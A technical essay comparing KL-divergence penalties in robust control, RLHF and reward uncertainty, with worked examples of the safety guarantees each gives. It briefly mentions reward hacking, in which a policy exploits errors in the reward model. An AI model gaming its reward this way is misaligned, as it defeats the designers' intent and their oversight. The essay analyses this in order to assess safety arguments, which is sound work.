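# KL penalties around a reference belief, a reference policy and a reference reward: what each one guarantees

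## KL divergence and the problem of an imperfect reference

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Economists and machine-learning engineers both use it to penalise departures from a reference distribution in proportion to the divergence. In robust control, a branch of economics, the penalty helps a decision-maker cope with a model of the world that may be wrong. Developers of language models use it to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour while they train it to earn a higher score. The two formulas differ by little more than a sign, but does the penalty protect against the same mistakes in both cases?

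A guarantee proved for one kind of reference does not automatically hold for another. Robust control starts from a belief about the world, language-model training starts from a policy, and a third approach starts from a reward function and asks how far the true one might lie from it. In each case, whoever sets the penalty knows that the reference is imperfect, and the penalty limits only departures from that reference. A safety argument that applies a guarantee about beliefs to behaviour therefore has a gap, even if every formula in it is correct. The three cases share a small amount of mathematics, and setting it out first makes their differences easier to see.

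### Beliefs, policies and rewards

A probability model assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) give the example of a farmer whose model links soil quality, fertiliser and crop yields. The farmer can infer the probable soil quality from an observed yield.

A policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A policy differs from a probability model in that designers can change the policy by training, but they cannot change the facts that a probability model describes. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or response, with higher numbers for better ones. When designers cannot write down what they really want (the true utility), they train on a stand-in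 called the proxy reward.

Expected utility combines beliefs with values by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, points out that someone who ranks plans this way behaves as if certain that the probability model is correct. For people who lack that certainty, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences, a rule that puts a KL penalty on alternative models.

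Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Developers start from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. In the procedure described in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they sample pairs of completions from this model and use preferences between them to train a reward model, which scores new completions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Because the reward model has errors, a policy trained only to maximise its score may exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason RLHF typically includes a KL penalty against a reference policy, often the fine-tuned model itself.

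### What the divergence measures

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. In words, it is the expected log-ratio of P to Q, with the expectation taken under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Two coins are enough for a calculation. Let Q be a fair coin and let P be a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Then

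KL(P‖Q) = 0.95 · log(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.5) = 0.610 − 0.115 = 0.495 nats.

Exchange the coins and the answer changes:

KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.05) = −0.321 + 1.151 = 0.830 nats.

The asymmetry arises because the average is weighted by only one of the two coins. The biased coin makes tails ten times rarer than the fair coin does. That large ratio gets a weight of one half when the fair coin supplies the weights, but only one twentieth when the biased coin does. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a penalty's effect depends on the order of its arguments. With the reference in second place, as in every penalty considered here, the penalty is large for moving probability onto outcomes the reference makes rare and much smaller for abandoning outcomes it makes common. For example, a coin that never lands tails has a KL divergence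 of only log 2 = 0.69 nats from a fair one.

The most important case for safety is a reference that gives some outcome zero probability. Suppose that Q is a two-headed coin and P is fair. The term for tails is now 0.5 · log(0.5/0), which is infinite. In general, KL(P‖Q) is infinite whenever P allows something that Q rules out. Any positive weight on the penalty, however small, therefore excludes such a P, so an outcome with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero in the solution of any KL-penalised problem. This can help when the reference is a policy that never takes some disastrous action, because the solution will never take it either. It can also be dangerous, since a reference belief that leaves out a real possibility excludes that possibility from consideration, however much it matters.

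Unlike a zero probability, a very small probability under Q keeps the KL divergence finite. If P puts all its probability on an outcome that has probability ε under Q, the divergence is log(1/ε) nats, which is 4.6 nats for a one-in-a-hundred outcome and only 13.8 for a one-in-a-million outcome. A large enough gain in score can outweigh the resulting penalty.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It adds up over independent parts, so ten tosses of the biased coin have a divergence of 4.95 nats from ten tosses of the fair one. A similar sum applies to text, which a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Implementations often estimate the penalty token by token, from the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities for each token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes.

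Finally, lumping outcomes together never increases the divergence. If two policies are close over whole responses, they are at least as close on any yes-or-no question about those responses, such as whether a response contains a dangerous instruction. But a rare event can still become much more likely when the divergence is small. An event with probability 1 in 100 under Q can have probability 8 in 100 under a P whose divergence from Q is only 0.1 nats.

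### One identity in two forms

Now give each outcome a score f(x), and let someone choose P so as to raise the expected score E_P[f] while paying a price β for each nat of divergence from Q. The best achievable result has a closed form:

max over P of { E_P[f] − β·KL(P‖Q) } = β log E_Q[exp(f/β)].

The distribution that achieves it is

P⁺(x) = Q(x) · exp(f(x)/β) / E_Q[exp(f/β)].

This operation, called exponential tilting, divides each score by the KL penalty coefficient, multiplies the corresponding reference probability by the exponential of the result, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

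The proof takes a few lines, and *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) contains a compact version. Take any P with finite divergence from Q. For each outcome, split the log-ratio of P to Q into two pieces, by way of the tilted distribution:

log(P/Q) = log(P/P⁺) + log(P⁺/Q) = log(P/P⁺) + f/β − log E_Q[exp(f/β)].

Average both sides under P, multiply by β and rearrange:

E_P[f] − β·KL(P‖Q) = β log E_Q[exp(f/β)] − β·KL(P‖P⁺).

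Only the last term on the right depends on P. It is never positive, and it is zero exactly when P = P⁺, which proves the claim. Any other P falls short of the optimal value by β times its divergence from P⁺.

The second form describes an opponent who chooses P to make the expected score as low as possible and who pays θ per nat. Replace f by −f and β by θ in the result above, and reverse the sign:

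min over P of { E_P[f] + θ·KL(P‖Q) } = −θ log E_Q[exp(−f/θ)],

with the solution

P⁻(x) = Q(x) · exp(−f(x)/θ) / E_Q[exp(−f/θ)].

Suppose the fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and both KL penalty coefficients are 1. Without tilting, the expected score is 0.5. The maximiser raises the probability of heads to 0.731, a KL divergence of 0.111 nats from the fair coin, and subtracting this penalty gives a net value of 0.620. The minimiser lowers the probability to 0.269, which has the same divergence, and adding the penalty gives 0.380. The two closed-form expressions give the same net values.

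Mathematicians call the identity the Donsker–Varadhan formula, and it appeared earlier in physics, in the work of Josiah Willard Gibbs. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states the maximum and minimum forms and the condition that the expected exponential on the right-hand side must be finite. This condition always holds for a finite list of outcomes with finite scores, but it can fail when scores are unbounded. If very high scores are not rare enough under Q, the maximum is infinite, and a chooser can gain without limit despite the penalty.

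The two forms differ in the direction of the tilt. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, handle both with a single formula whose parameter, the reciprocal of the penalty per nat used here, can be positive or negative. Positive values describe an agent that chooses its own actions, and negative values describe an agent that anticipates its environment and fears the worst. As the penalty per nat rises without bound, both solutions approach the reference Q. As it falls to zero, P⁺ concentrates on the best outcome that Q allows and P⁻ on the worst.

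The same symbols can therefore describe a system improving its own behaviour or an imagined adversary corrupting the system's beliefs about the world. Gottwald and Braun note a similar double use in economics, where expressions of this form describe both decision-makers with limited resources and robust decision-makers with limited precision in their models. Which reading applies depends on what P and Q are distributions over and on who chooses P, not on the algebra.

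### A floor under every alternative

A minimum is a lower bound on everything it ranges over. Moving the penalty to the other side of the second identity therefore gives a statement about every distribution P, including those that no adversary would pick:

E_P[f] ≥ −θ log E_Q[exp(−f/θ)] − θ·KL(P‖Q).

The first term on the right depends only on the reference and the score. The second reduces the lower bound by θ for each nat of divergence between P and Q. If we can calculate with Q and have an upper bound on how far the real distribution is from it, we can guarantee a minimum expected score without knowing the real distribution. Most formal guarantees for KL penalties are versions of this inequality.

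The lower bound holds for every positive θ, but some choices make it far more informative than others. For example, suppose the reference is again a fair coin, with heads worth 1, and the real coin lands heads only 10% of the time. The real coin's KL divergence from the reference is 0.368 nats, and its expected score is 0.1. With θ = 1 the lower bound is 0.012, which is nearly useless. With θ = 0.5 it is 0.099, almost exactly the real value. The best θ is the one whose tilted distribution has the same KL divergence from the reference as the real distribution does, so someone who can only guess that divergence also has to guess θ.

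*Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) derives the opposite bound, on how far an expected score can rise, and approximates it for small permitted divergences. If P may lie at most C nats from the reference, the largest possible shift in the expected score is close to √(2·V·C), where V is the variance of the score under the reference. For the fair coin, V is 0.25, so a limit of 0.02 nats allows a shift of about 0.1. Because of the square root, making the limit four times as strict to improve safety only halves the possible shift.

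The inequality has two limitations. First, when P allows something that Q rules out, the divergence is infinite and the floor drops to minus infinity, so the inequality gives no protection. Second, the same score f appears on both sides, so the inequality covers errors in the distribution but not errors in f. If f is a faulty proxy reward, the guarantee applies only to the proxy, not to the true reward.

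### Three responses and a doubtful score

The comparisons that follow all use the same example, in which a language model can answer a prompt with response A, B or C. Before reinforcement learning, it nearly always gives A. The reward model scores A lowest and C highest, but its high score for C may be wrong. C is worth 3 if that score is right, but does harm and is worth −5 if it is wrong. The scores for A and B are correct in both cases.

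| Response | Probability under the reference policy π0 | Proxy reward | True utility if the proxy is right | True utility if the proxy is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 3 | −5 |

The designers' reference belief q puts probability 0.95 on "right" and 0.05 on "wrong". If they trust q fully, C has an expected utility of 0.95 · 3 − 0.05 · 5 = 2.60, well above B's 1. The reference policy, which almost never gives C, earns an average proxy reward of only 0.12.

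All three kinds of reference appear here. The policy π0 is a distribution over the responses A, B and C, and β sets the penalty for moving probability among them. The belief q is a distribution over "right" and "wrong", and θ sets the penalty for moving probability between those two. The proxy column is the reference reward, and the last column is the alternative to it. Distances from π0 and from q are both in nats, but the first depends only on the policy and the second only on the belief about the proxy. A policy that always answers C is log 100 = 4.61 nats from π0, and a belief that the proxy is certainly wrong is log 20 = 3.00 nats from q.

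## How to tell which kind of reference a penalty uses

The algebra of a KL penalty does not reveal which kind of reference it uses, so anyone who assesses a safety argument has to identify the reference before checking what the argument proves. Four questions usually settle it:

1. Is the distribution over states of the world, actions or reward functions?
2. Does the system choose the departure from the reference, or does an adversary?
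3. Do the designers doubt the reference or rely on it?
4. What happens as the price per nat rises?

| | Reference belief | Reference policy | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over | States of the world, or models of them | Actions (in RLHF, responses) | Reward functions |
| Who chooses the departure | An imagined adversary | The system, through training | An imagined adversary |
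| Doubted or relied on | Doubted: a best guess that may be wrong | Relied on: a starting point that designers trust more than the reward | Doubted: the best available reward, which may be wrong |
| Effect of a higher price | The adversary distorts less, so the plan hedges less | The system stays closer to its starting behaviour | The adversary stays closer to the reference reward, so the plan hedges less |

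The first row gives the only substantive difference between a reference reward and a reference belief, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In the three-response example, q is a belief about whether a reward is correct. A KL penalty around a reference reward needs a distribution over reward functions, so a single reward function is not enough.

### Doubt and reliance

Strzalecki describes multiplier preferences as a game in which the decision-maker first picks a plan and an adversary called Nature then picks the probabilities. The decision-maker regards q as a best guess and wants a plan that still does tolerably well if the guess is inaccurate.

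RLHF has no such opponent. Training itself moves the policy, and the penalty limits how far because designers trust the starting point more than the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for this trust. Near the reference policy, the reward model is in the region where it was trained, and the quality of the language is known to be reasonable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that a model that learns too much from one reward can get worse at things that reward doesn't cover.

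Designers who train a policy further do not consider the reference ideal, so they rely on it only to a limited extent, and some replace it during training. Suppose developers train to the optimum with β = 1 in the three-response example, make the result the new reference, and train again with the same β. The share of response C rises from 1% to 14.9% and then to 72%, the same share that a single run with β = 0.5 would produce. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with lowering β on a matching schedule while keeping the original reference. In theory, both methods have the same optimum in every round. In the experiments, the schedule did better than a fixed β, but resets did better still, perhaps because the penalty then keeps the policy near the good region reached in the previous round. For an assessor,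 the penalty's reference policy therefore matters as much as the value of β.

### Why a high θ and a high β have opposite effects

In both problems, a larger penalty coefficient keeps the solution near the reference. A high θ restrains the adversary, so the planner has less to guard against, whereas a high β restrains the system itself.

The three-response example shows the reversal in numbers. A robust planner applies the multiplier rule to q to choose between always giving B and always giving C. B is worth 1 whether or not the proxy is right, so its value is 1 at every θ. Separately, an RLHF system maximises the proxy reward with a penalty around π0.

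| Price per nat | Value of always giving C, if θ is this price | Robust planner's choice | Share of C in the trained policy, if β is this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.50 | B | 72% |
| 2 | 0.39 | B | 4.1% |
| 10 | 2.41 | C | 1.3% |

As θ rises from 2 to 10, the planner switches from the safe response to the doubtful one, while raising β over the same range makes the system give the doubtful response less often. As θ grows without bound, multiplier preferences approach expected utility (*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, 2018), so the value of C rises to 2.60, the figure for someone who trusts q fully. As β grows without bound, C's share falls to the 1% it had before training.

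Using a large KL coefficient "to be safe" is reasonable for β, provided the reference policy is itself safe. For θ it is backwards, because a designer who wants more caution about the world has to lower θ. Some formulas limit the divergence instead of penalizing it, which reverses the direction again, since a larger limit has the same effect as a smaller coefficient.

### Words and letters that mislead

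The phrase "reference model" has two established meanings. Economists use it for a model of the world. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), decision-makers consider other models because they fear that the reference model q is incorrect. In RLHF, the phrase means the reference policy, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines as a frozen policy, typically the fine-tuned model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows the pretrained base model as the reference policy.

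The claim that "the KL penalty protects against errors in the reference model" is defensible in economics, where the Hansen–Sargent penalty has that purpose, but it is close to the opposite of the truth in RLHF. If the reference policy has an undesirable behavior that the reward model doesn't penalize, the KL penalty helps preserve that behavior, and a higher β strengthens this effect.

Other names are less likely to mislead, but they vary more between papers. Strzalecki uses "reference probability" or "approximating model", and *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* uses "benchmark model". All three terms refer to beliefs.

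The letters in a penalty don't show which kind of reference it uses, because their meanings vary between papers. In RLHF papers, θ usually stands for the weights of the neural network. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses the belief penalty λ·KL(P‖Q_θ), where λ is the penalty's weight and θ is a parameter of the model that may be misspecified. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, write π0 for how a physical system moves without control.

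### Todorov's KL control: when the policy is the world model

In the usual account of control, an agent picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, removed the intermediate step and let the agent choose the transition probabilities themselves. Left alone, the system moves from state x to the next state with probabilities p(·|x), its passive dynamics. The agent may substitute other probabilities u(·|x), and in each state it pays

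c(x) + KL(u(·|x)‖p(·|x)),

where c(x) is the cost of being in that state. The agent minimises the total over time. The solution is again an exponential tilt: it multiplies each passive transition probability by exp(−v), where v is the lowest total cost still to come from the state reached, and rescales. With this tilt the central equation of optimal control becomes linear, which makes it much easier to solve.

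Todorov illustrates the idea with a coin that is fair under the passive dynamics. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The agent minimizes expected cost plus divergence from the fair coin by biasing the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27. Making tails certain would lower the expected cost further, but the added divergence would exceed that reduction.

The adversary in the earlier coin example also lowered the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.27. That hurt the agent because heads was a reward, whereas here the agent benefits from the same change because heads is a cost. Both problems minimise an expectation plus a KL term and have the same solution, so this form alone doesn't show that there is an adversary. The reader has to check whether the expectation is of a cost or a reward.

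KL control resembles a penalty around a reference policy, because the agent chooses how to depart from the passive dynamics and a larger penalty weight keeps it closer to them. It seems to use a reference belief if we ask only what the distributions are over, because u and p are over states of the world. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) allows the chosen probabilities to be read either as the agent's dynamics or as a random policy over actions with deterministic effects. Ortega and Braun treat KL control as the special case in which every variable is an action, so any randomness comes from the agent's limited deliberation rather than the environment.

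Designers trust the passive dynamics p to describe accurately what happens without control, but they need not think p good, as they would an RLHF reference. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, the passive dynamics come from physics, and the penalty represents the energy needed to depart from them. The penalty gives no protection if p is wrong, because the agent plans as if it can impose whatever u it selects. The agent at least avoids planning transitions that p makes impossible, because u must be zero wherever p is zero.

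A related limitation, which Todorov notes, is that the framework cannot represent disturbances the agent could not cause itself, because the control and the noise must be able to cause the same transitions. A robust planner would want a belief penalty for those disturbances.

In single-turn text generation, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, so a language model that sets token probabilities also sets transition probabilities. In that sense, RLHF on single responses is a form of KL control. This no longer holds when a user replies or a software tool returns a result, because the model does not set the probabilities of those transitions.

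Dvijotham and Todorov add an adversary to the same setting. The controller proposes transition probabilities and is penalized for their distance from the passive dynamics, measured by a Rényi divergence (a family that includes KL). The adversary sees the proposal and picks the probabilities that the system actually follows, with a penalty of 1/α per nat of KL divergence from the proposal. Both players choose distributions over the same states, so the reader can identify the kind of penalty only by checking who is choosing. The adversary's reference is the controller's proposal. The system still drifts towards states that are better for the controller when α is below 1, but when α is above 1 the adversary dominates and the system drifts towards worse ones.

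### Both penalties in one objective

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, combine a policy penalty with a belief penalty and give each its own coefficient. Their agent has a reference policy π0 and a belief μ about m, the unknown parameters that govern how the environment responds to actions. Write r(a,m) for the expected reward of action a if m is correct. For a single step and a pessimistic agent, the objective in the notation used here is

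max over π, min over ψ of { Σ_a π(a) · [ Σ_m ψ(m|a)·r(a,m) + θ·KL(ψ(·|a)‖μ(·|a)) ] − β·KL(π‖π0) }.

The adversary chooses the distorted belief ψ to minimise the objective, so the penalty on ψ has a plus sign, while the agent chooses the policy π to maximise it, so the penalty on π has a minus sign. For an optimistic agent, the minimum over ψ becomes a maximum and +θ becomes −θ. In a multi-step problem, r also includes the discounted value of the next state.

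The solution applies the variational identity twice. The adversary's tilt first gives each action a cautious value,

V(a) = −θ log Σ_m μ(m|a)·exp(−r(a,m)/θ),

and the agent then tilts its reference policy by that value:

π(a) ∝ π0(a)·exp(V(a)/β).

Grau-Moya and colleagues write both coefficients as inverse prices. Their α is 1/β here, and their β is −1/θ for a pessimistic agent, so a reader who carries their symbols over unconverted will get the directions wrong. Three familiar kinds of planning appear as limits:

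| Kind of planning | Their α | Their β | Policy price β here | Belief price θ here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a known model | → ∞ | any value | → 0 | any value, since μ allows only the true m |
| Bayesian | → ∞ | → 0 | → 0 | → ∞ |
| Robust | → ∞ | → −∞ | → 0 | → 0 |

The policy penalty vanishes in all three. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, has a positive β and no belief penalty. In the three-response example with β = 1, the trained policy gives C in 14.9% of cases if it is trained on the proxy as given, and in 10.5% if it is trained on expected utility under q. Adding a belief penalty with θ = 2 to the latter lowers the share to 1.3%, with β unchanged.

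In a simulation by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the two penalties change different parts of a plan. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth +1, past holes worth -1 and "chance tiles" that push it in unpredictable directions. The reference policy is uniformly random. With a strong policy penalty (their α = 3), the agent often makes random moves, so it avoids the narrow corridors beside the holes and takes a broad one. With a weaker penalty (α = 11), it moves precisely enough to use a narrow corridor. The belief coefficient determines which side of the grid the agent prefers, because a pessimistic agent avoids the chance tiles and an optimistic one walks over them.

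The strong policy penalty made this agent clumsier because its reference policy moves at random. Staying close to a reference policy is safe only to the extent that the reference policy is safe.

Data also affect the two penalties differently. As observations accumulate, μ concentrates on the true parameters, which leaves the adversary nothing to distort, so the belief penalty stops influencing the plan. A policy penalty with a fixed coefficient keeps the agent's behaviour short of optimal however much the agent learns, as Grau-Moya and colleagues point out.

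A formula with two coefficients may have two penalties of the same kind. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies a decision-maker with two belief penalties and no policy penalty. For example, an investor with two economic forecasts might fear both that each forecast is wrong and that she has weighted them badly. Hashidate proves that the two penalties reduce to a single KL penalty if and only if their coefficients are equal. The belief penalty of Grau-Moya and colleagues covers only the weights, because their adversary can shift probability between models of the environment but cannot alter any one model.

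A belief penalty and a policy penalty can also merge, but only if the agent is optimistic, meaning that it maximises over ψ as well as π. If the two penalties have equal weights, they then become one KL penalty on the joint distribution of actions and facts. Such an agent shifts its beliefs towards the outcomes it prefers. In the three-response example with both weights at 1, it would plan as if the chance that C is harmful were about 2 in 100,000, when the chance under q is 1 in 20. So when a single KL penalty covers whole histories, including both actions and outcomes, it is worth checking that the system really controls everything in them.

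## A reference belief: what the Hansen–Sargent penalty guarantees

A KL penalty around a reference belief guarantees a lower bound on a plan's expected utility. It does not limit how much the plan can differ from earlier behaviour.

### The game and its solution

In the game behind multiplier preferences, the planner picks a plan a, and the adversary replies with a probability model p of the possible states s, at a price of θ per nat. The plan's robust value is

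V(a) = min over p of { Σ p(s)·u(a,s) + θ·KL(p‖q) },

where u(a,s) is the utility of plan a in state s. The planner chooses the plan with the highest robust value. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe the adversary as a way to find where a plan is fragile and to compute bounds on its performance.

The minimum form of the variational identity gives the solution:

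V(a) = −θ log Σ q(s)·exp(−u(a,s)/θ).

The adversary's model is q tilted towards the states where this plan does badly. Hansen and Sargent report in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* that it has been called a statistical version of Murphy's law.

With two states, the tilt multiplies the odds of the bad state by exp(gap/θ), where the gap is the difference in utility between the states. In the three-response example, the gap is 8 for always giving C and zero for always giving B, so that second policy's robust value stays at 1.

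| θ | Factor on the odds of "wrong" | Adversary's probability of "wrong" | Robust value of always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit (full trust in q) | 1 | 5% | 2.60 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.7% | 2.10 |
| 2.45 | 26 | 58% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2,981 | 99.4% | −2.01 |

A planner who must choose a single response picks C at θ = 5 and B at θ = 1, switching at about θ = 2.45. The robust value is the expected utility under the adversary's model plus the penalty, so it should not be read as the worst-case expected utility. At θ = 5, C's robust value consists of 1.35 in expected utility under that model and 0.75 in penalty.

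The size of θ is meaningful only relative to the units of utility. Strzalecki proves that multiplying every utility by a constant leaves choices unchanged only if θ is multiplied by the same constant, so a safety case that reports "θ = 5" also needs to report its utility scale.

### Why this equals risk-sensitive control

The logarithm in the formula for V does not affect how plans rank, so the planner might as well maximise

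Σ q(s)·[−exp(−u(a,s)/θ)].

This is ordinary expected utility under q, with the utility function transformed to give losses more weight. A planner who trusts q completely but dislikes risk in this particular way makes the same choices as one who doubts q. Engineers had used the criterion under the name risk-sensitive control since Jacobson's work in 1973, well before economists interpreted it as doubt about a model. Hansen and colleagues show that the two planners' problems also have the same decision rule when choices are made over time, because they share one Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation now to the values of the situations that may follow.

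When utility is normally distributed under q, with mean μ and variance s², the robust value is μ − s²/(2θ). QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, a lecture on early work by Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini, explains the factor of two. The adversary lowers the mean by s²/θ, and the penalty adds half of that back. When utility isn't normal, the formula overstates the robust value of plans with rare large losses. For C at θ = 5, it gives 2.30, while the exact value is 2.10.

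### What the floor promises

In this notation, the general lower bound for every model p is

expected utility of plan a under p ≥ V(a) − θ·KL(p‖q).

For always giving C at θ = 5, the floor compares with the true expected utility as follows.

| True probability of "wrong" | Nats from q | Floor | Actual expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 2.10 | 2.60 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.99 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
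| 30% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.83 | −2.05 | −1.00 |

If the proxy is wrong 20% of the time, four times as often as the designers believed, they still get the 1.40 that the floor guarantees. The result is so close to the floor because 20% is almost exactly the probability the adversary would have picked.

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, say that a robust rule limits how fast performance can deteriorate as the model gets worse. That limit is θ. Lowering θ makes the floor flatter but also lowers its starting point. At θ = 1, the floor for C starts at −2.01 and falls by only 0.14 by the time "wrong" has a probability of 20%, which is a weak guarantee for a plan that actually earns 1.40. For any given θ, all the floors fall at the same rate, so the plan with the highest robust value has the highest floor at every distance from q.

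The guarantee is narrower than the word "robust" suggests. The chosen plan may not be the best one under the true model. The planner with θ = 5 chooses C, but B is better once the probability of "wrong" passes 25%. The guarantee also depends on how far the truth is from q, which nobody observes. To turn the floor into a number, someone has to argue that the truth lies within, say, 0.14 nats of q, and the penalty provides no support for that claim.

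The formula also doesn't refer to how the system behaved before. The language model in the example gave B 9% of the time, so a policy that always gives B lies log(1/0.09) = 2.41 nats from the reference policy, but the robust planner incurs no penalty for that distance. It would incur none even for choosing a response that the earlier model never gave. A lower θ makes the planner more cautious about C only because C does badly if the proxy is wrong, not because C was rare before training.

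### Penalty and constraint

The planner can limit the adversary instead of penalizing it. Under constraint preferences, the adversary may pick any model within η nats of q without penalty. This version fits the way people state safety claims ("performance stays above 1.4 for every model within 0.14 nats"). It is a case of an older theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which a decision-maker holds a set of probability models and judges each plan by the model under which it does worst.

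Let V(θ) be the best robust value that any plan achieves under the penalty, and K(η) the best under the limit. Hansen and colleagues link the two by a pair of formulas known as a Legendre transform:

V(θ) = min over η of { K(η) + θη },

K(η) = max over θ of { V(θ) − θη }.

θ links the two versions. It is the amount of value the planner loses per nat as the limit loosens. In the example, a limit of 0.14 nats corresponds to θ = 5.13. The penalised value there is 2.12, and subtracting 5.13 × 0.14 gives 1.40, the value under the limit.

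But the θ that matches a given limit depends on the problem, so the two rules can disagree about particular plans. If the limit is 0.225 nats, the adversary can raise the probability of "wrong" to 25%, which makes always giving C worth exactly 1, the same as B. A penalty of θ = 4.33 leads the adversary to the same model, but it gives C a robust value of 1.98, nearly twice B's. The difference of 0.98 is the penalty term, which only the penalty rule counts towards the plan's value. We therefore can't set θ to match a limit for one plan and then use that θ to compare other plans as the limit would.

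Most applied work uses the penalty because it keeps the planner's problem simpler. Over many periods, a fixed limit on total KL divergence adds a variable to the problem, to track how much of the limit the adversary has left, while a constant penalty per nat requires no such variable.

### What the axioms add

Why charge in KL divergence and not in some other measure of distance? Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, start from a much wider class. Their variational preferences rank plans by

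min over p of { expected utility under p + c(p) },

where c is almost any convex cost that is zero for at least one model. Setting c to θ·KL(p‖q) gives multiplier preferences. A cost of zero inside some set of models and infinity outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and with it constraint preferences. If the cost is infinite everywhere except at q, expected utility returns.

Maccheroni and his co-authors derive this form from conditions on choice, the two most important being weak certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Weak certainty independence concerns plans mixed with an outcome of known odds, and it implies that adding the same amount of utility in every state raises a plan's value by that amount. Under uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two plans likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either.

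The example shows how strongly the planner can prefer to randomise. At θ = 2.45, always giving B and always giving C are both worth 1, but choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 1.54 if the adversary must choose its model before the coin lands. At θ = 1, always giving C is worth −2.01, yet the best randomised policy still gives C 23% of the time and is worth 1.23. A low θ is therefore not enough to keep C rare. A planner that looks very cautious when restricted to one response may, once allowed to randomise, give the doubtful response far more often than the original language model, which gave it 1% of the time.

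Strzalecki adds one more condition, the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. If two plans have identical results whenever some event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those identical results are. A decision-maker with variational preferences who obeys this principle must have multiplier preferences, provided at least three distinct events matter to them. Constraint preferences generally violate the principle, because the adversary has one allowance for all states, and the shared part of the two plans affects where the adversary can best use it.

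The proof shows why the divergence has to be KL. The sure-thing principle makes the value of a plan a sum over states, Σ q(s)·φ(u(a,s)), for some increasing function φ. Weak certainty independence requires that adding a constant to every utility never change the ranking of plans. Only two kinds of φ satisfy both axioms, a straight line and the negative exponential −exp(−u/θ). The straight line gives expected utility, and the exponential gives the risk-sensitive criterion, which the variational identity turns into a KL penalty.

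That gives someone who accepts the axioms a good reason to prefer KL divergence to the alternatives. It is not evidence that q is close to the truth, and it does not determine the value of θ.

### Setting θ by detection error

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose to set θ by asking what the data could have ruled out. A planner should worry about models that the available record cannot easily tell apart from q, and need not worry about models that the record would already have exposed. For each θ they compute the adversary's model and imagine a statistician who uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide whether that model or q produced the data. The detection error probability is the average of the two ways of being wrong:

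½·P(test picks the adversary's model, when q is true) + ½·P(test picks q, when the adversary's model is true).

An error probability of one half means that the test does no better than a coin toss, and one near zero means that the planner fears a model the data already contradict. Lowering θ makes the adversary's model more extreme and the error probability smaller. The analyst picks an error probability that seems reasonable and then finds the θ that produces it.

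In the simplest case, the adversary shifts the mean of a normally distributed shock by w standard deviations in each of N periods. The error probability is then Φ(−w√N/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the bound that Anderson and colleagues derive for more complicated models reduces to ½·exp(−N·w²/8). Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a method for computing the exact error probability in several consumption models.

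The best-known application concerns share prices. Shares have earned so much more than safe bonds that a standard model can explain the gap only if people are implausibly afraid of risk. According to QuantEcon's lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, Tallarini's version of the model needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 if consumption follows a random walk and about 75 if it fluctuates around a trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds coefficients that high in insurance or personal investments. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in their paper of the same name, answered that the coefficient measures doubt about the model of consumption growth, and that plausible detection error probabilities bring the predicted price of risk close to what the data require.

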